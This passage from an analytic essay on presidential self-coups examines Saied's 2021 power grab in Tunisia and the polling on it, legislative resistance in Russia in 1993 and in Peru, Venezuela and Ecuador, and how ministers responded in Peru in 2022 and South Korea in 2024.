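4. Their approval makes it less risky for soldiers and officials to obey.

Tunisia in 2021 seems to fit all four steps, and pollsters kept asking Tunisians about it for years afterwards.

### Tunisia before 25 July 2021

Tunisia was the only democracy to survive from the Arab uprisings of 2011. Its 2014 constitution divided executive power between a president and a prime minister who depended on parliament's support. Kais Saied, a professor of constitutional law who belonged to no party, won the presidency in 2019 with 73% of the vote after promising to fight corruption. The largest party in parliament was Ennahda, an Islamist party that had taken part in government since the revolution.

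In 2020 Saied put forward Hichem Mechichi as prime minister, but they soon fell out. *Tunisia's Leap into the Unknown* (Fabiani, 2021) reports that Mechichi dropped Saied's choice of interior minister in January 2021 and that Saied refused to swear in the new government. Saied therefore helped cause the deadlock that he later gave as a reason for closing parliament.

Tunisia's economy had shrunk by 8.8% and the government was running a deficit of 11.4% of GDP. Only 8% of Tunisians were fully vaccinated against Covid-19. On 15 July, 205 people died of it, the world's highest death rate per head that day according to *Tunisia's Popular Coup?* in New Lines Magazine. Mechichi and several ministers reportedly spent the next day at a luxury resort. A vaccination drive that month had ended in stampedes, and videos showed patients gasping on hospital floors. Ennahda added to the anger by seeking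 compensation for activists the old dictatorship had persecuted.

Mehdi Laouiti, a 33-year-old entrepreneur, had created a Facebook event in May calling for protests on 25 July, Tunisia's Republic Day. More than a thousand people gathered in Tunis despite a lockdown and 42°C heat, and demanded the dissolution of parliament. In other cities, crowds attacked Ennahda's offices. The police had dispersed most of the Tunis protesters by 4 p.m.

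That evening Saied invoked Article 80 of the constitution, its emergency clause. He dismissed Mechichi, froze parliament for 30 days, lifted its members' immunity and took control of public prosecutions. The army sealed off parliament and occupied the state broadcaster's headquarters. People came out to celebrate and cheered passing army vehicles. The next day, soldiers at the gates stopped the speaker, Ennahda leader Rached Ghannouchi, from entering parliament, according to New Lines Magazine's *In Tunisia, It's Uncertain That Warming a Political Freeze Will Yield*.

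### Saied's reading of Article 80

Article 80 of Tunisia's constitution let the president take any measures that an imminent danger to the country made necessary. He first had to consult the prime minister and the speaker and inform the president of the Constitutional Court. Parliament was to remain in permanent session, and the president could not dissolve it. Saied froze parliament without dissolving it and told his critics to take some law classes, but a frozen parliament cannot be in session.

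The Constitutional Court could have ruled after 30 days on whether the emergency should continue, but it did not exist. The parties had taken years to agree on its members. In April 2021, parliament approved a law setting it up, but Saied would not sign it, according to the Africa Center for Strategic Studies' *Tunisia in Crisis*.

Ibrahim Belguith, a Tunisian lawyer, challenged President Kais Saied's emergency measures at the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights. The court ruled in Belguith's favour in September 2022, after Tunisia had adopted a new constitution (*Ibrahim Ben Mohamed Ben Ibrahim Belguith v. Republic of Tunisia*, 2022). The judges accepted that Saied's stated aim of restoring the normal working of the state could be legitimate. But they found no evidence that an imminent danger existed or that he had followed the required procedure, and they called the measures disproportionate.

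### Rule by decree and its aftermath

On 24 August 2021 Saied extended the freeze on parliament until further notice. On 22 September he issued Decree 117, which set aside most of the constitution and barred appeals against his decrees. In February 2022 he dissolved the Supreme Judicial Council, which oversaw the appointment and discipline of judges, and replaced it with a provisional body. On 30 March he dissolved parliament after members met online to vote against his measures. In June he gave himself the power to dismiss judges and removed 57.

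Saied also asked for public support, but few people took part. Only 534,915 people, about 7.5% of the electorate, answered an online consultation early in 2022, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *Tunisians back presidential system in largely snubbed poll*. Ennahda and other parties boycotted the referendum on his constitution on 25 July. Middle East Policy Council's *Tunisia's Constitutional Referendum* gives the preliminary result as 94.6% in favour on a turnout of 30.5%, so about 29% of registered voters said yes. The new constitution replaced the parliamentary system with a presidential one and, according to Cherif (2022) in *Tunisia the dismantling of a democracy*, limited the opposition's influence.

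In October 2024 Saied won a second term with about 91% of the vote on turnout below 30%. On 3 September 2026 Tunisia's highest court upheld sentences of up to 45 years for 34 opposition leaders, lawyers and businessmen convicted of conspiracy, according to allAfrica's *Tunisia Court Upholds Long Sentences in Mass Trial of Opposition Figures* (2026). Arab News' *Tunisia's top court upholds opposition convictions in a state security case* reports that the defendants include 82-year-old Ahmed Nejib Chebbi and that Saied has called some of his opponents traitors and terrorists. Sihem Ben Sedrine, who led the commission on the old dictatorship's abuses, was sentenced to a combined 25 years in June 2026 and later to another five. She was still free pending appeal when Amnesty International's *Authorities Escalate Assault On Human Rights With Five-Year Prison Sentence* (2026) was published.

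### How far to trust the polls

Emrhod Consulting polled 900 people between 26 and 28 July 2021. The Independent's *Poll shows strong support for Tunisian president despite turmoil* reports that 87% backed Saied's measures and 3% opposed them. But 42% also said they were worried about the country's future, according to Zoja's *Saïed had Carefully Paved the Way for the Suspension of Democracy* (2021).

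Later figures come from The National (2021), Arab Barometer's *Tunisia Report*, and the Tunisian news site Inkyfada, which describes a survey by Robert Kubinec and Amr Yakout.

| Date | Pollster | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 26–28 July 2021 | Emrhod | 87% support the measures |
| November 2021 | Emrhod | 72% are satisfied with Saied |
| Late 2021 | Arab Barometer | More than 80% have confidence in Saied |
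| 2023 | Arab Barometer | About 75% have confidence in Saied |
| July–August 2023 | Kubinec and Yakout, direct question | About 30% oppose the closure and the new constitution |
| July–August 2023 | Kubinec and Yakout, protected question | About 50% oppose them |

The July 2021 poll is probably the least affected by fear, because Saied had not yet begun mass arrests of his opponents. However, it was taken while people were celebrating and he was promising to act for only 30 days. By 2023 the government was putting politicians and journalists on trial for criticising it, so people had reason to be careful when answering a pollster face to face or by phone.

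Kubinec and Yakout tried to measure that fear in an online survey of 830 people. They asked half of the respondents directly whether they opposed Saied's moves. The other half saw two statements, that their mother was born between January and March and that they opposed his moves, and said only whether exactly one was true or whether both or neither were. Nobody could tell from an answer what a particular person thought, but because about a quarter of people are born in those months, the researchers could estimate the share who opposed him. If nobody opposed Saied, 75% would answer "both or neither", and if everybody did, 25% would. The answers implied that about half opposed him, with a plausible range of 40% to 60%.

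One weakness of the method is that people who answer at random split evenly between the two answers, which pulls the estimate toward 50% opposition. If true opposition were 30% and half of the respondents answered carelessly, the estimate would be 40%, the bottom of the researchers' range. Careless answers can't explain the whole result, because opposition was about ten points higher among men than among women. *Measuring the Emperor's Clothes*, a preprint about a similar survey of 924 Tunisians, estimates that between 10% and 30% oppose Saied but would not say so directly. The lower half of that range seems safer. The preprint also finds that moderate opponents were more afraid to answer honestly than radical ones.

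Open opposition had grown too. Only 3% opposed the measures in July 2021, but about 30% of Kubinec and Yakout's respondents later said they did when asked directly. The surveys differed in wording and methods, but that is unlikely to explain a tenfold difference. Arab Barometer's *Tunisia Report* (2026) finds that opinion has since "largely stabilized" and that more people rate the economy positively than in any of its earlier surveys. It is based on face-to-face interviews with 1,023 people while leading critics were in prison, so it probably overstates support for the government.

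### Does the crisis discredit parliament?

The evidence for this step is strong in Tunisia. Good Authority's *Do Tunisians still want democracy?* reports a survey of 1,200 people that Nate Grubman and Milan Svolik conducted just after Saied's election in 2019. On average, Tunisians thought the transition to democracy had brought more political freedom, but also more corruption, unemployment and crime. Those who saw the largest increases in prices, unemployment and crime also judged Ennahda's leaders harshly. In other surveys, the share of Tunisians rejecting rule by a strongman fell from nearly 80% in 2013 to 39% in 2020.

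Saied had been president for almost two years by July 2021, so the crisis could have discredited him too. He seems to have avoided blame because he had no party and the prime minister ran most of the government. A president who governs alone would find it harder to blame others. Many countries have unpopular parliaments that no leader closes, so a discredited parliament makes a self-coup easier but doesn't explain why one happens.

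### Does the leader's explanation matter?

Saied's supporters had been blaming Ennahda all day before he spoke. Survey experiments also suggest that a leader's stated reasons change few minds.

For *The Americas*, Albertus and Grossman (2021) surveyed about 4,400 people in each of Argentina, Brazil, Mexico and the United States. Respondents read about a president in another country who had replaced independent civil servants or prosecutors with loyalists, or added friendly judges to the supreme court. In the court scenario, each person read one of three randomly chosen justifications: that the existing judges were biased, that voters had given the president a mandate, or that the opposition had bent the appointment rules first. The choice of justification made almost no difference.

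None of their scenarios involved an emergency or the closing of a parliament, and a few lines about a fictional president are a weak substitute for months of speeches by a real one. Clayton (2022) found a larger effect in experiments in the United States. People saw "groundwork", steps that make a later seizure of power possible, as much less threatening than the seizure itself. When leaders of their own party defended the groundwork as good for democracy, a majority often supported it. Saied's 30-day freeze may have looked like groundwork to many Tunisians. He extended it a month later and set aside most of the constitution a month after that, never asking them to approve all of this at once.

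### Do people accept the closure?

Approval of the self-coups was high in Peru and Tunisia, but accepting one does not mean giving up on democracy. Grubman and Svolik also asked Tunisians to choose between invented candidates with randomly assigned positions. Candidates with undemocratic positions lost to democratic ones about 60% of the time, but won about half of the contests when they seemed less corrupt. Voters punished candidates more often for wanting to criminalise speech than for wanting the president to take power from other institutions. Saied, who ran against corruption and promised to protect basic rights, was the kind of candidate they were most willing to forgive.

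Voters are also more forgiving of leaders on their own side. Albertus and Grossman found that only about 11% of people overall supported the purges. But in Brazil and the United States, about 40% of the sitting president's voters supported packing the court, compared with about 10% of opposition voters in Brazil and 15% in the United States. The president in the story was fictional and had no connection to their party. *The Majoritarian Threat to Liberal Democracy* offers one explanation, based on two experiments in the United States, that many voters see whatever an elected leader does as democratic.

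Even people who disapprove may do nothing. About 60% to 65% of Albertus and Grossman's respondents opposed impeaching a president who packed the court, and most preferred to wait for the next election. Waiting is a reasonable way to deal with a bad policy, but it offers much less protection against a leader who is changing who can stand for election or who counts the votes.

### Does approval make soldiers obey?

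Chin and Wright argue in Asia Times that soldiers may get nervous and defect during mass protests against a coup. Crowds that cheer the army should have the opposite effect. But in Tunis, the soldiers were already heading to parliament when people began cheering them, and the pollster Emrhod did not start its survey until the next day. Tunisian officers later told Grewal that they obeyed out of duty to a civilian president. He had also given the army posts and promotions.

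Officers could guess how the public would react because they knew how many votes Saied had won and had seen the protests that day. Expected approval may have reassured them, but the evidence isn't enough to separate its effect from that of their other reasons for obeying.

Approval probably did more to restrain civilian groups. The UGTT, Tunisia's powerful trade union federation, could have called a general strike, but it asked only that the goals and duration of the emergency measures be specified. Associations of lawyers, judges and journalists called for respect for the constitution. The analyst Youssef Cherif said at the time that anyone who called the event a coup would look like an Ennahda sympathiser. Ennahda was so unpopular that few organisations wanted to resist alongside it.

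### Whether approval comes first

Claims of crisis fail more often when people can't see the crisis for themselves. Pedro Castillo's case against Congress won him little support in Peru in 2022, and few South Koreans saw any sign of the "anti-state forces" that Yoon Suk Yeol cited in 2024. Guatemala in 1993, where the guerrilla threat was weak, also fits this pattern. But a leader doesn't need a believable crisis if the armed forces are united behind closing parliament, as they were in Uruguay.

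Approval can also follow success. Fujimori's rating in Lima jumped 28 points in the month he closed Congress, so a poll taken afterwards can't show how much support he had when his commanders chose sides. People may back a leader because he looks like the winner, or because they think everyone else backs him. Surveys from Guatemala during Serrano's six days in control, or from other failed attempts before the outcome was clear, would help separate these effects. Without such surveys, a high rating after a successful self-coup is weak evidence that public opinion caused the success.

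In Tunisia, approval most likely mattered in the first weeks, when unions and professional associations were deciding whether to resist, and much less later. By the time Kubinec and Yakout found that up to half of Tunisians might oppose the closure, Saied had replaced the judicial council, written his own constitution and begun jailing his rivals. Discontented Tunisians no longer had a parliament or an independent court that could act on their behalf.

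## How legislatures fight back

Legislators can meet elsewhere when their parliament building is closed. Peruvian legislators did so in 1992 and Tunisian ones in 2022, but neither group got its parliament reopened. Russia's deputies held their building for two weeks in 1993 but also lost. Legislators can still win, as South Korea's did within hours in December 2024, but they need help from people outside the chamber.

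| Counter-move | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Emergency session | A quorum and a place to meet |
| Vote to remove the leader | The required majority and a legal ground |
| Rival president | Officials and commanders who will take his orders |
| Session elsewhere or online | Other people's willingness to treat it as a real sitting of parliament |

### Russia, 1993

Russia's parliament had two levels. The Congress of People's Deputies, with about a thousand members, could amend the constitution and remove the president. The Supreme Soviet, a smaller body drawn from the Congress, passed laws between the Congress's sessions. Voters had elected the deputies in March 1990, when Russia was still part of the Soviet Union. One of them was Boris Yeltsin, who became the Supreme Soviet's chairman and in 1991 won Russia's first presidential election.

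Parliament gave Yeltsin emergency powers to carry out economic reform, but turned against him as the economy shrank by 14.5% in 1992. That December it refused to confirm his choice of prime minister, Yegor Gaidar. In March 1993 an attempt to impeach Yeltsin fell 72 votes short of the 689 required. In a referendum a month later, most voters expressed confidence in him and favoured early parliamentary elections. But the Constitutional Court had ruled that early elections needed the support of half the whole electorate, and the proposal fell short of that.

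By early September Yeltsin had decided to dissolve parliament. According to *The Russian Military's Role in Politics* (1995), from the US Institute for National Strategic Studies, he visited two elite army divisions and judged that they would support him, though he didn't tell the officers his plans. His defence, interior and security ministers agreed to the plan on 12 September. Five days later they asked for a delay because parliament's leaders had found out about it, and he gave them two days.

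On 21 September Yeltsin announced Decree 1400 on television. It ended the work of both bodies and called a constitutional referendum and parliamentary elections for December. The existing constitution would apply only where it did not contradict the decree, according to *ОКТЯБРЬСКИЙ КРИЗИС 1993*, an article on the Russian educational site History.ru.

Under that constitution, a president who used his powers to dissolve an elected body immediately lost those powers. The Constitutional Court met overnight and found that the decree violated many of the constitution's articles and was grounds for removing Yeltsin, although several judges dissented. The Supreme Soviet declared that his powers had ended and transferred them to Vice President Alexander Rutskoy, a former air force general.

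Congress took longer to assemble because regional executive officials, who mostly sided with Yeltsin, obstructed the deputies. It reached its quorum of more than 628 only on the evening of 23 September, and then confirmed that Yeltsin had ceased to be president at 8 p.m. on the 21st.

Rutskoy took over as acting president and appointed his own defence, interior and security ministers. Most of Russia's regional councils supported parliament, according to History.ru's *СЕНТЯБРЬСКО-ОКТЯБРЬСКИЙ КРИЗИС 1993 Г*. But most regional executives supported Yeltsin, and their support helped him more than the councils' resolutions helped Rutskoy.

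Yeltsin cut off electricity, telephones and hot water to the parliament building, known as the White House, and on 28 September police surrounded it with barbed wire. He hoped the isolated deputies would give up. Valery Zorkin, the Constitutional Court's chairman, proposed holding early presidential and parliamentary elections on the same day. Support for the idea grew among regional leaders, but Yeltsin's side did not accept it, and talks hosted by the Orthodox Church ended without agreement on 2 October.

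### The army's hesitation

The Defence Ministry's governing board had voted unanimously for neutrality on 22 September. Defence Minister Pavel Grachev reportedly supported the decision, despite his earlier promises to Yeltsin. In a survey of city residents three days later, 62% wanted the military to stay out of the conflict, as did 80% of the servicemen in the sample.

The army's neutrality produced a stalemate. Yeltsin had enough police to seal off the White House, but nobody with troops would enforce the court ruling in parliament's favor.

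On the afternoon of 3 October, more than 10,000 demonstrators broke through the police lines. Rutskoy urged them to seize the mayor's office and the Ostankino television centre. They took the mayor's office, but special forces were already guarding Ostankino. After an explosion killed one of the soldiers there, the others opened fire and killed more than 40 people.

The army was badly prepared for this. Two days earlier the Defence Ministry had sent thousands of soldiers from units around Moscow to help harvest potatoes and cabbages, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Eruption of Violence Points Up Disarray at the Kremlin*. Yeltsin telephoned Grachev repeatedly, but no troops came. The general staff backed Yeltsin only at about 10 p.m., after polling regional commanders by telephone.

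When Yeltsin reached the Defence Ministry in the early hours, the generals had no plan. A captain from the presidential guard suggested attacking the White House with ten tanks. In an interview excerpt published by the National Security Archive, Grachev says he asked for a written order and never received one. Yeltsin writes in his memoir that he had an aide prepare the order.

Yeltsin then met officers of Alpha and Vympel, the special forces units that were to enter the parliament building. When he asked whether they would obey, nobody answered, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Regime Hung by Thread, Yeltsin Says of Revolt* (1994), which reports on his memoir. Vympel's commanders refused. Alpha moved only after a sniper killed one of its officers, and then persuaded the defenders to surrender.

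By then tanks had been shelling the White House for hours. Troops arrested Rutskoy and the parliament's speaker, Ruslan Khasbulatov. Some accounts give the official death toll as 147 and others as 123, and many researchers think both figures are far too low. Grachev replied "many, in short" when an interviewer asked him about estimates of 200 to 400 deaths.

The generals may have hesitated because they did not know who would win. Gaidar went on television that night to call Yeltsin's supporters into the streets, partly to convince the army that the president had public backing. But Taylor, in *Russia's Passive Army*, finds that officers' norms best explain the army's reluctance to intervene in politics between 1992 and 1999.

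Both explanations fit the vote for neutrality, but the norms help explain why the generals changed their minds. After the attack on Ostankino, they could tell themselves that they were restoring public order rather than choosing a president. Parliament had also offended them by naming a rival defence minister, General Vladislav Achalov, which looked like an attempt to split the army.

Few soldiers joined parliament's side. Grachev counted about two dozen individual officers and two groups of nearly 20 men each, whom the authorities stopped on the way. Many more resisted Yeltsin's order to deploy. Many officers were reluctant to fight for Yeltsin, but very few were willing to take orders from Rutskoy.

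Yeltsin suspended the Constitutional Court, banned opposition parties and newspapers, and told the regional councils that had opposed him to disband. The constitution that voters approved in December strengthened the presidency and abolished the vice presidency, whose holder parliament had backed as a rival to Yeltsin. The new parliament was hardly friendlier to him. The main pro-Yeltsin party won only about 15% of the vote, and the parliament amnestied Rutskoy and Khasbulatov in February 1994. But the old parliament never met again, so the seizure of power succeeded.

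### Was it a self-coup?

Yeltsin acted suddenly, by decree, against another branch of government, and the Constitutional Court found the act illegal. He admitted in his memoir that he was "breaking the law—albeit a bad law". The Hudson Institute's *When Russian Democracy Died* says that many Russians saw the decree as an illegal power grab, and blames it for the later rise of a dictatorship.

Thomas Pickering, then the US ambassador in Moscow, rejected that view. In an oral history excerpted by the National Security Archive (2023), he said that if Yeltsin had not acted, there would probably have been another attempt to restore communism, followed by a long civil conflict. Yeltsin's defenders can also point to the armed men in the White House and the attack on Ostankino, but those came after the decree, so they can't have been the reason for it.

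The way Russia's parliament was elected also supports the defence of Yeltsin's decision to close it. Cameron notes that parties did not compete in the 1990 elections, as they had in those that produced the congresses of Peru and Guatemala. He finds attacks on communist-dominated assemblies easier to reconcile with the goal of democratization. But he still counts Russia as a self-coup, because closing an elected assembly overturns the result of an election. The National Security Archive adds that the same parliament had made Yeltsin its chairman and given him his emergency powers.

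Pickering's argument is about whether the self-coup was justified. Nobody can test his prediction of civil conflict, but Russia could probably have replaced the 1990 parliament without tanks. On 24 September Congress voted for simultaneous presidential and parliamentary elections by the following March. In Yeltsin's defence, the deputies had ignored a similar offer from him earlier that month, so his decree may have changed their minds. Even so, the vote gave him a way to get a new parliament, and he turned it down.

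### Rival presidents

A legislature can name a rival president to give officials who object to a self-coup someone else they can lawfully obey. It usually picks the person next in line under the constitution, so that the choice looks like an ordinary succession.

In Peru, members of the closed Congress swore in Máximo San Román, Fujimori's first vice president, as president on 21 April 1992, 16 days after the self-coup. The military commanders had already declared their support for Fujimori. San Román had a sound legal claim, but no ministry or army unit would act on it.

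Rutskoy was much better placed. He had a court's finding, a vote of Congress, most regional councils and a military reputation, and he took over on the first night. But he had to appoint ministers to look like a government, and each appointment made it clear that a serving minister would lose his job if Rutskoy won. Any rival president is likely to have this problem. Grachev was wavering, and Rutskoy's victory would have ended his career.

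Juan Guaidó's claim to the Venezuelan presidency rested on a disputed election rather than a sudden closure of the legislature. The opposition-led National Assembly argued that Maduro's re-election in 2018 had been a sham and that the presidency therefore became vacant when his first term ended in January 2019. The constitution passes a vacant presidency to the speaker in some circumstances. Guaidó, as speaker, declared himself acting president on 23 January, and more than 50 governments recognised him.

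Foreign recognition gave Guaidó power, but only abroad. The United States let his appointees take control of Citgo, an American oil refiner owned by the Venezuelan state. Inside Venezuela, Maduro still paid the soldiers and ran the ministries. On 30 April 2019 Guaidó appeared near a Caracas air base with a small group of soldiers and called on the rest of the military to rise up, but the high command stayed with Maduro. At the end of 2022 opposition legislators voted to abolish his interim government.

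Foreign recognition determines which president other governments deal with, but officials in the capital still get their orders and salaries from whoever controls their ministries. Switching to a rival president is dangerous unless colleagues and superiors switch too. Foreign governments can pay or shelter a few defectors, but they can't run a police force or a tax office from abroad.

Legislatures have had more success naming a new president after the old one has lost control. Guatemala's Congress chose Ramiro de León Carpio in 1993, after the army had abandoned Serrano and he had left the country, so nobody had to choose between two presidents.

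### Tunisia's online session

The Tunisian parliament that Saied froze in July 2021 did not hold another full session until 30 March 2022. Two days earlier, the Assembly's governing office, chaired by Speaker Rached Ghannouchi, decided to hold the session online, according to MENA Affairs. Security forces were still keeping the building closed, and parliament's website was blocked. The members met on GoToMeeting, a commercial video-conferencing service, Peoples Dispatch reports.

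Deputy speaker Tarek Fetiti, an independent, led the session. Ghannouchi's party, Ennahda, was widely disliked, so the choice of an independent may have been meant to show that the protest was not Ennahda's alone.

Tunisia's parliament voted to repeal President Saied's exceptional measures with 116 of its 217 members in favor, more than the 109 votes needed to pass a law. DW's *Tunisian president announces dissolution of parliament* (2022) reports that 124 members attended, while the International Commission of Jurists' *Tunisia* (2022) gives 121, but the difference doesn't affect the result. Saied called the session an attempted coup and dissolved parliament the same day.

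Article 80, the emergency clause Saied had relied on since July 2021, barred him from dissolving parliament. He instead cited Article 72 of the constitution, which describes the president as head of state and guarantor of the constitution but doesn't give him the power to dissolve parliament. Prosecutors soon investigated at least 20 members of parliament under Article 72 of the penal code, which prescribes death for trying to change the form of government, according to Amnesty International's *Tunisia* (2022). Police questioned at least nine of them, including Ghannouchi.

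A majority of the elected members of Tunisia's parliament voted to reject Saied's rule by decree. The vote did not end it, since Tunisia still had no constitutional court to rule on the matter, and it gave Saied an occasion to dissolve the parliament he had already frozen.

Members of Tunisia's parliament could have tried to meet online in July 2021, before officials had spent months carrying out Saied's decrees. It is unclear whether a majority of 109 would have voted against him then, while he was still popular.

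### When a vote binds

The cases differ in how quickly the legislature voted, how many members supported the vote, how clear its legal basis was, and who was ready to obey it.

| Vote | Time since the leader's act | Support | Legal ground | Who acted on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, September 1993 | Hours for the Supreme Soviet, two days for Congress | About two-thirds of deputies attended Congress | Automatic loss of office | Regional councils, but no senior commander |
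| Ecuador, April 2005 | Five days | 60 of 100 | "Abandonment" of office, a weak claim | The armed forces |
| Tunisia, March 2022 | Eight months | 116 of 217 | Saied's breach of Article 80 | Nobody |
| Peru, December 2022 | About two hours | 101 of 130 | "Moral incapacity" | The police and the vice president |
| South Korea, December 2024 | About two and a half hours | 190 of 300 | Parliament's right to end martial law | The troops and the cabinet |

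A fast vote against a self-coup helps because soldiers and officials have not yet committed themselves. In Peru in 2022 and South Korea in 2024, they were still deciding what to do when the result was announced. But a fast vote can still fail if nobody enforces it, as in Russia in 1993, where the Supreme Soviet also acted within hours.

Large majorities also help. When members of the leader's own party vote against him, as some did in Seoul, commanders can see that he will struggle to recover even if they help him. They can infer much less from a narrow vote, or from one in which only his known enemies take part. Tunisia's parliament cleared the legal threshold by seven votes, and most of Russia's deputies had been opposing Yeltsin for a year.

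A clear constitutional rule seems to help legislatures less than one might expect. Russia had perhaps the clearest rule of the five, but it did not save parliament. Ecuador's Congress, meeting outside its own building, removed Gutiérrez for abandoning his post while he was still in the presidential palace. The army accepted the vote anyway, because a weak legal argument can be enough for officers who want a president removed.

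A legislature is more likely to be obeyed if it can cancel an emergency order without removing the leader. South Korea's Assembly needed soldiers only to stop and return to barracks, while Russia's Congress needed generals to accept a new commander-in-chief and act against the old one. Stopping is much easier, because an officer can do it without knowing who will be president next week.

Readiness to obey the legislature is the only condition that separates the successful votes from the failures in all five cases. It is also the hardest to judge in advance. Grachev promised Yeltsin support, voted for neutrality and finally sent tanks, all within a month. Legislatures can settle the other conditions beforehand. Standing rules could let members meet online if they can't reach the building, and specify how to verify their votes and who must publish the result. Tunisia's members had no such rule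 to rely on when Saied called their session illegal.

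## Ministers and officials who refuse

A self-coup needs the cooperation of ministers, police and clerks as well as soldiers. Chin and Wright say in Asia Times that most failed self-coups fail because military and party leaders defect.

Officials asked to help close a parliament may go to prison if the leader loses, so helping him becomes more dangerous the less likely he seems to win. The order may also conflict with the rules of their profession. Refusing is easier if they have time to find out whether their colleagues will refuse too. A leader who acts by surprise denies them that time, but he also starts without anyone's promise to help. Much of Pedro Castillo's government in Peru deserted him within about two hours in December 2022. Most of Yoon Suk Yeol's ministers in South Korea kept quiet in December 2024, but his attempt still failed.

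### Peru, 7 December 2022

Castillo took office in July 2021 after beating Keiko Fujimori, the former president's daughter. Congress could remove a president for "permanent moral incapacity" with 87 of its 130 votes. The opposition's first motion to remove him, in December 2021, never reached a debate, and its second, in March 2022, got 55 votes, according to Notife's *Pedro Castillo disolvió el Congreso y decretó toque de queda en Perú*. Congress was to vote on a third on 7 December 2022. La Nación's *Autogolpe fallido en Perú* reports that the opposition's more pessimistic forecasts fell short of 87 votes, and Primicias' *Así fue el 'suicidio político' del expresidente de Perú, Pedro Castillo* (2022) says nobody expected the motion to pass.

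Castillo seems to have been less sure. One of La Nación's sources said Castillo could not count on every vote from Perú Libre, the party that had nominated him. Former aides were also talking to investigators. His former intelligence chief testified on the Tuesday, and a former senior housing official spoke to a congressional committee from prison on the Wednesday.

On Tuesday night the plan was to fight the motion in Congress. Four ministers were going to speak for Castillo alongside his lawyers, and some had rehearsed. When they arrived at the palace on Wednesday, one minister noticed cameras and lights set up for a televised address and asked what it was about. He told La Nación that he glimpsed the labour minister, Alejandro Salas, telling Castillo not to do it. The prime minister, Betssy Chávez, and her predecessor, Aníbal Torres, firmly backed the president. The trade minister was silent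 and seemed to hesitate. Palace press staff said that Chávez had brought in the crew from the state television channel, whose head she had recently appointed. These sources had all resigned by the time they spoke, so they had reason to stress their own surprise and Chávez's guilt.

Shortly before noon, Castillo announced on air that he was temporarily dissolving Congress, installing an emergency government that would rule by decree, and reorganising the justice system (Taj 2022, *Peru's President Tried to Dissolve Congress. By Day's End, He Was Arrested*). He also imposed a curfew from 10 p.m. to 4 a.m.

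Several ministers left the palace as soon as the broadcast ended, already planning to announce their resignations on Twitter. Vocero (2022) lists the ministers of economy, justice, labour and foreign affairs among those who quit, along with Peru's ambassador to the United Nations. OnCuba News relays unconfirmed reports that the head of the army, Walter Córdova, also resigned. Vice President Dina Boluarte called the decree a coup. The armed forces and the police said in a joint statement that any act against the constitutional order violated the constitution and that they would not comply with it.

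Congress opened its sitting at 12:32 p.m., according to Congreso de la República del Perú's *Temas tratados en la 25.a sesión del Pleno del Congreso* (2022). Before breaking off at 1:51 p.m., it removed Castillo by 101 votes to 6, with 10 abstentions. Chávez resigned during the vote. The other ministers, ambassadors and lawyers had already left, and unlike them she gave no principled objection.

Minutes after the vote, police detained Castillo on the road and took him to a police headquarters in Lima. Torres went with him as his lawyer. Congress resumed at 3:49 p.m., swore in Boluarte as president about four hours after the broadcast, and closed at 4:10 p.m.

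Castillo almost certainly lost his office because of the decree. To survive the vote, he needed 44 of the 130 members not to support removal, but only 29 withheld their support. Nothing else between the forecasts and the vote is likely to have changed so many legislators' minds.

### The cabinet room in Seoul

A South Korean president who declares martial law needs a cabinet meeting and the signatures of the prime minister and the relevant ministers. On 3 December 2024 Yoon began calling a few ministers to his office between 8 and 9 p.m. The defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, and the interior minister, Lee Sang-min, were there first, and Prime Minister Han Duck-soo and others followed.

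The most detailed record of the evening is security-camera footage, which a Seoul court reviewed minute by minute at Han's trial. Financial News' *He nodded as Yoon went to declare martial law* (2026) summarises the court's findings. At about 10:04 p.m. the finance minister, Choi Sang-mok, and the foreign minister, Cho Tae-yul, were trying to talk Yoon out of declaring martial law while Han stood by in silence. The formal meeting lasted from 10:16 to 10:18. As Yoon left to make his announcement, Han nodded to him, which the judges took as a sign that the cabinet's part was over.

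Nobody took minutes at the cabinet meeting held before South Korea's president declared martial law in 2024. In Asia Business Daily's *That Night President's 'Notification'... Martial Law Cabinet Meeting Without Minutes*, the agriculture minister, Song Mi-ryung, said that she arrived late, heard "martial law" from someone beside her and thought that somebody should stop it. She said that the president came in briefly and left, and that the ministers then listened on someone's mobile phone as he declared martial law.

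Only Choi and Cho raised their hands against the plan in front of the president, according to The Korea Times' *Cabinet members felt frozen with fear* (2025). Cho followed Yoon towards the briefing room, still arguing. When their staff later demanded to know why they had not resisted, other ministers said they had been too frightened, because they thought the army might surround them. One had wondered whether soldiers would seize his home. Fear is easier to admit than agreement, but their explanation is believable, since they had only minutes to react and the defence minister was on the president's side.

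Reuters' *South Korea's impeached prime minister says cabinet expressed concerns* (2025) quotes Han giving parliament a different account of the meeting, in which "everyone objected" and raised problems with the decision. The footage doesn't support this. A few minutes after Yoon left the room, Choi asked Han why he had not actively opposed the plan, and Han replied that he had. In court, according to Financial News (2025), he conceded that he had never used the word "oppose" and said he had thought it better for experienced figures like Choi and Cho to speak up.

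Any one of the ministers at Yoon's briefing that night could have broken the quorum by walking out, though they may not have realised it. The Constitutional Court's verdict on Yoon, translated in The Korea Herald's *Special Note*, counts the prime minister and nine other cabinet members there. With Yoon, that made 11, exactly the quorum.

Judges have disagreed about whether that would have mattered. Han was charged with helping the insurrection by proposing the cabinet meeting, which made martial law look lawful. Two lower courts convicted him, but the Supreme Court overturned that part of the verdict in 2026, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Top court partially reverses ruling in former prime minister's martial law case*. The majority reasoned that a cabinet meeting could not have constrained Yoon, who acted alone as soon as he had a quorum. Three dissenting justices thought that Han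 knew the declaration was illegal and concentrated on gathering enough ministers when he should have tried to stop it.

The majority is probably right about Yoon. He gave the ministers no chance to state their views and went ahead without their signatures, so a missing minister would hardly have stopped him. But he did wait for the quorum, which suggests he wanted the appearance of a cabinet decision. If ministers had denied him that, the declaration's illegality would have been plainer to the people who received his orders over the next few hours.

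Troops and police moved without the required signatures, which shows how little a formal requirement can achieve by itself. According to the Korea Herald's *Court upholds most charges against ex-PM Han Duck-soo, but cuts jail term*, the appeals court found that Han tried to collect signatures after the declaration. It also found that, once martial law had ended, he signed a revised proclamation meant to fix the original's legal flaws, then threw it away. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction over the false document.

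### Officials outside the room

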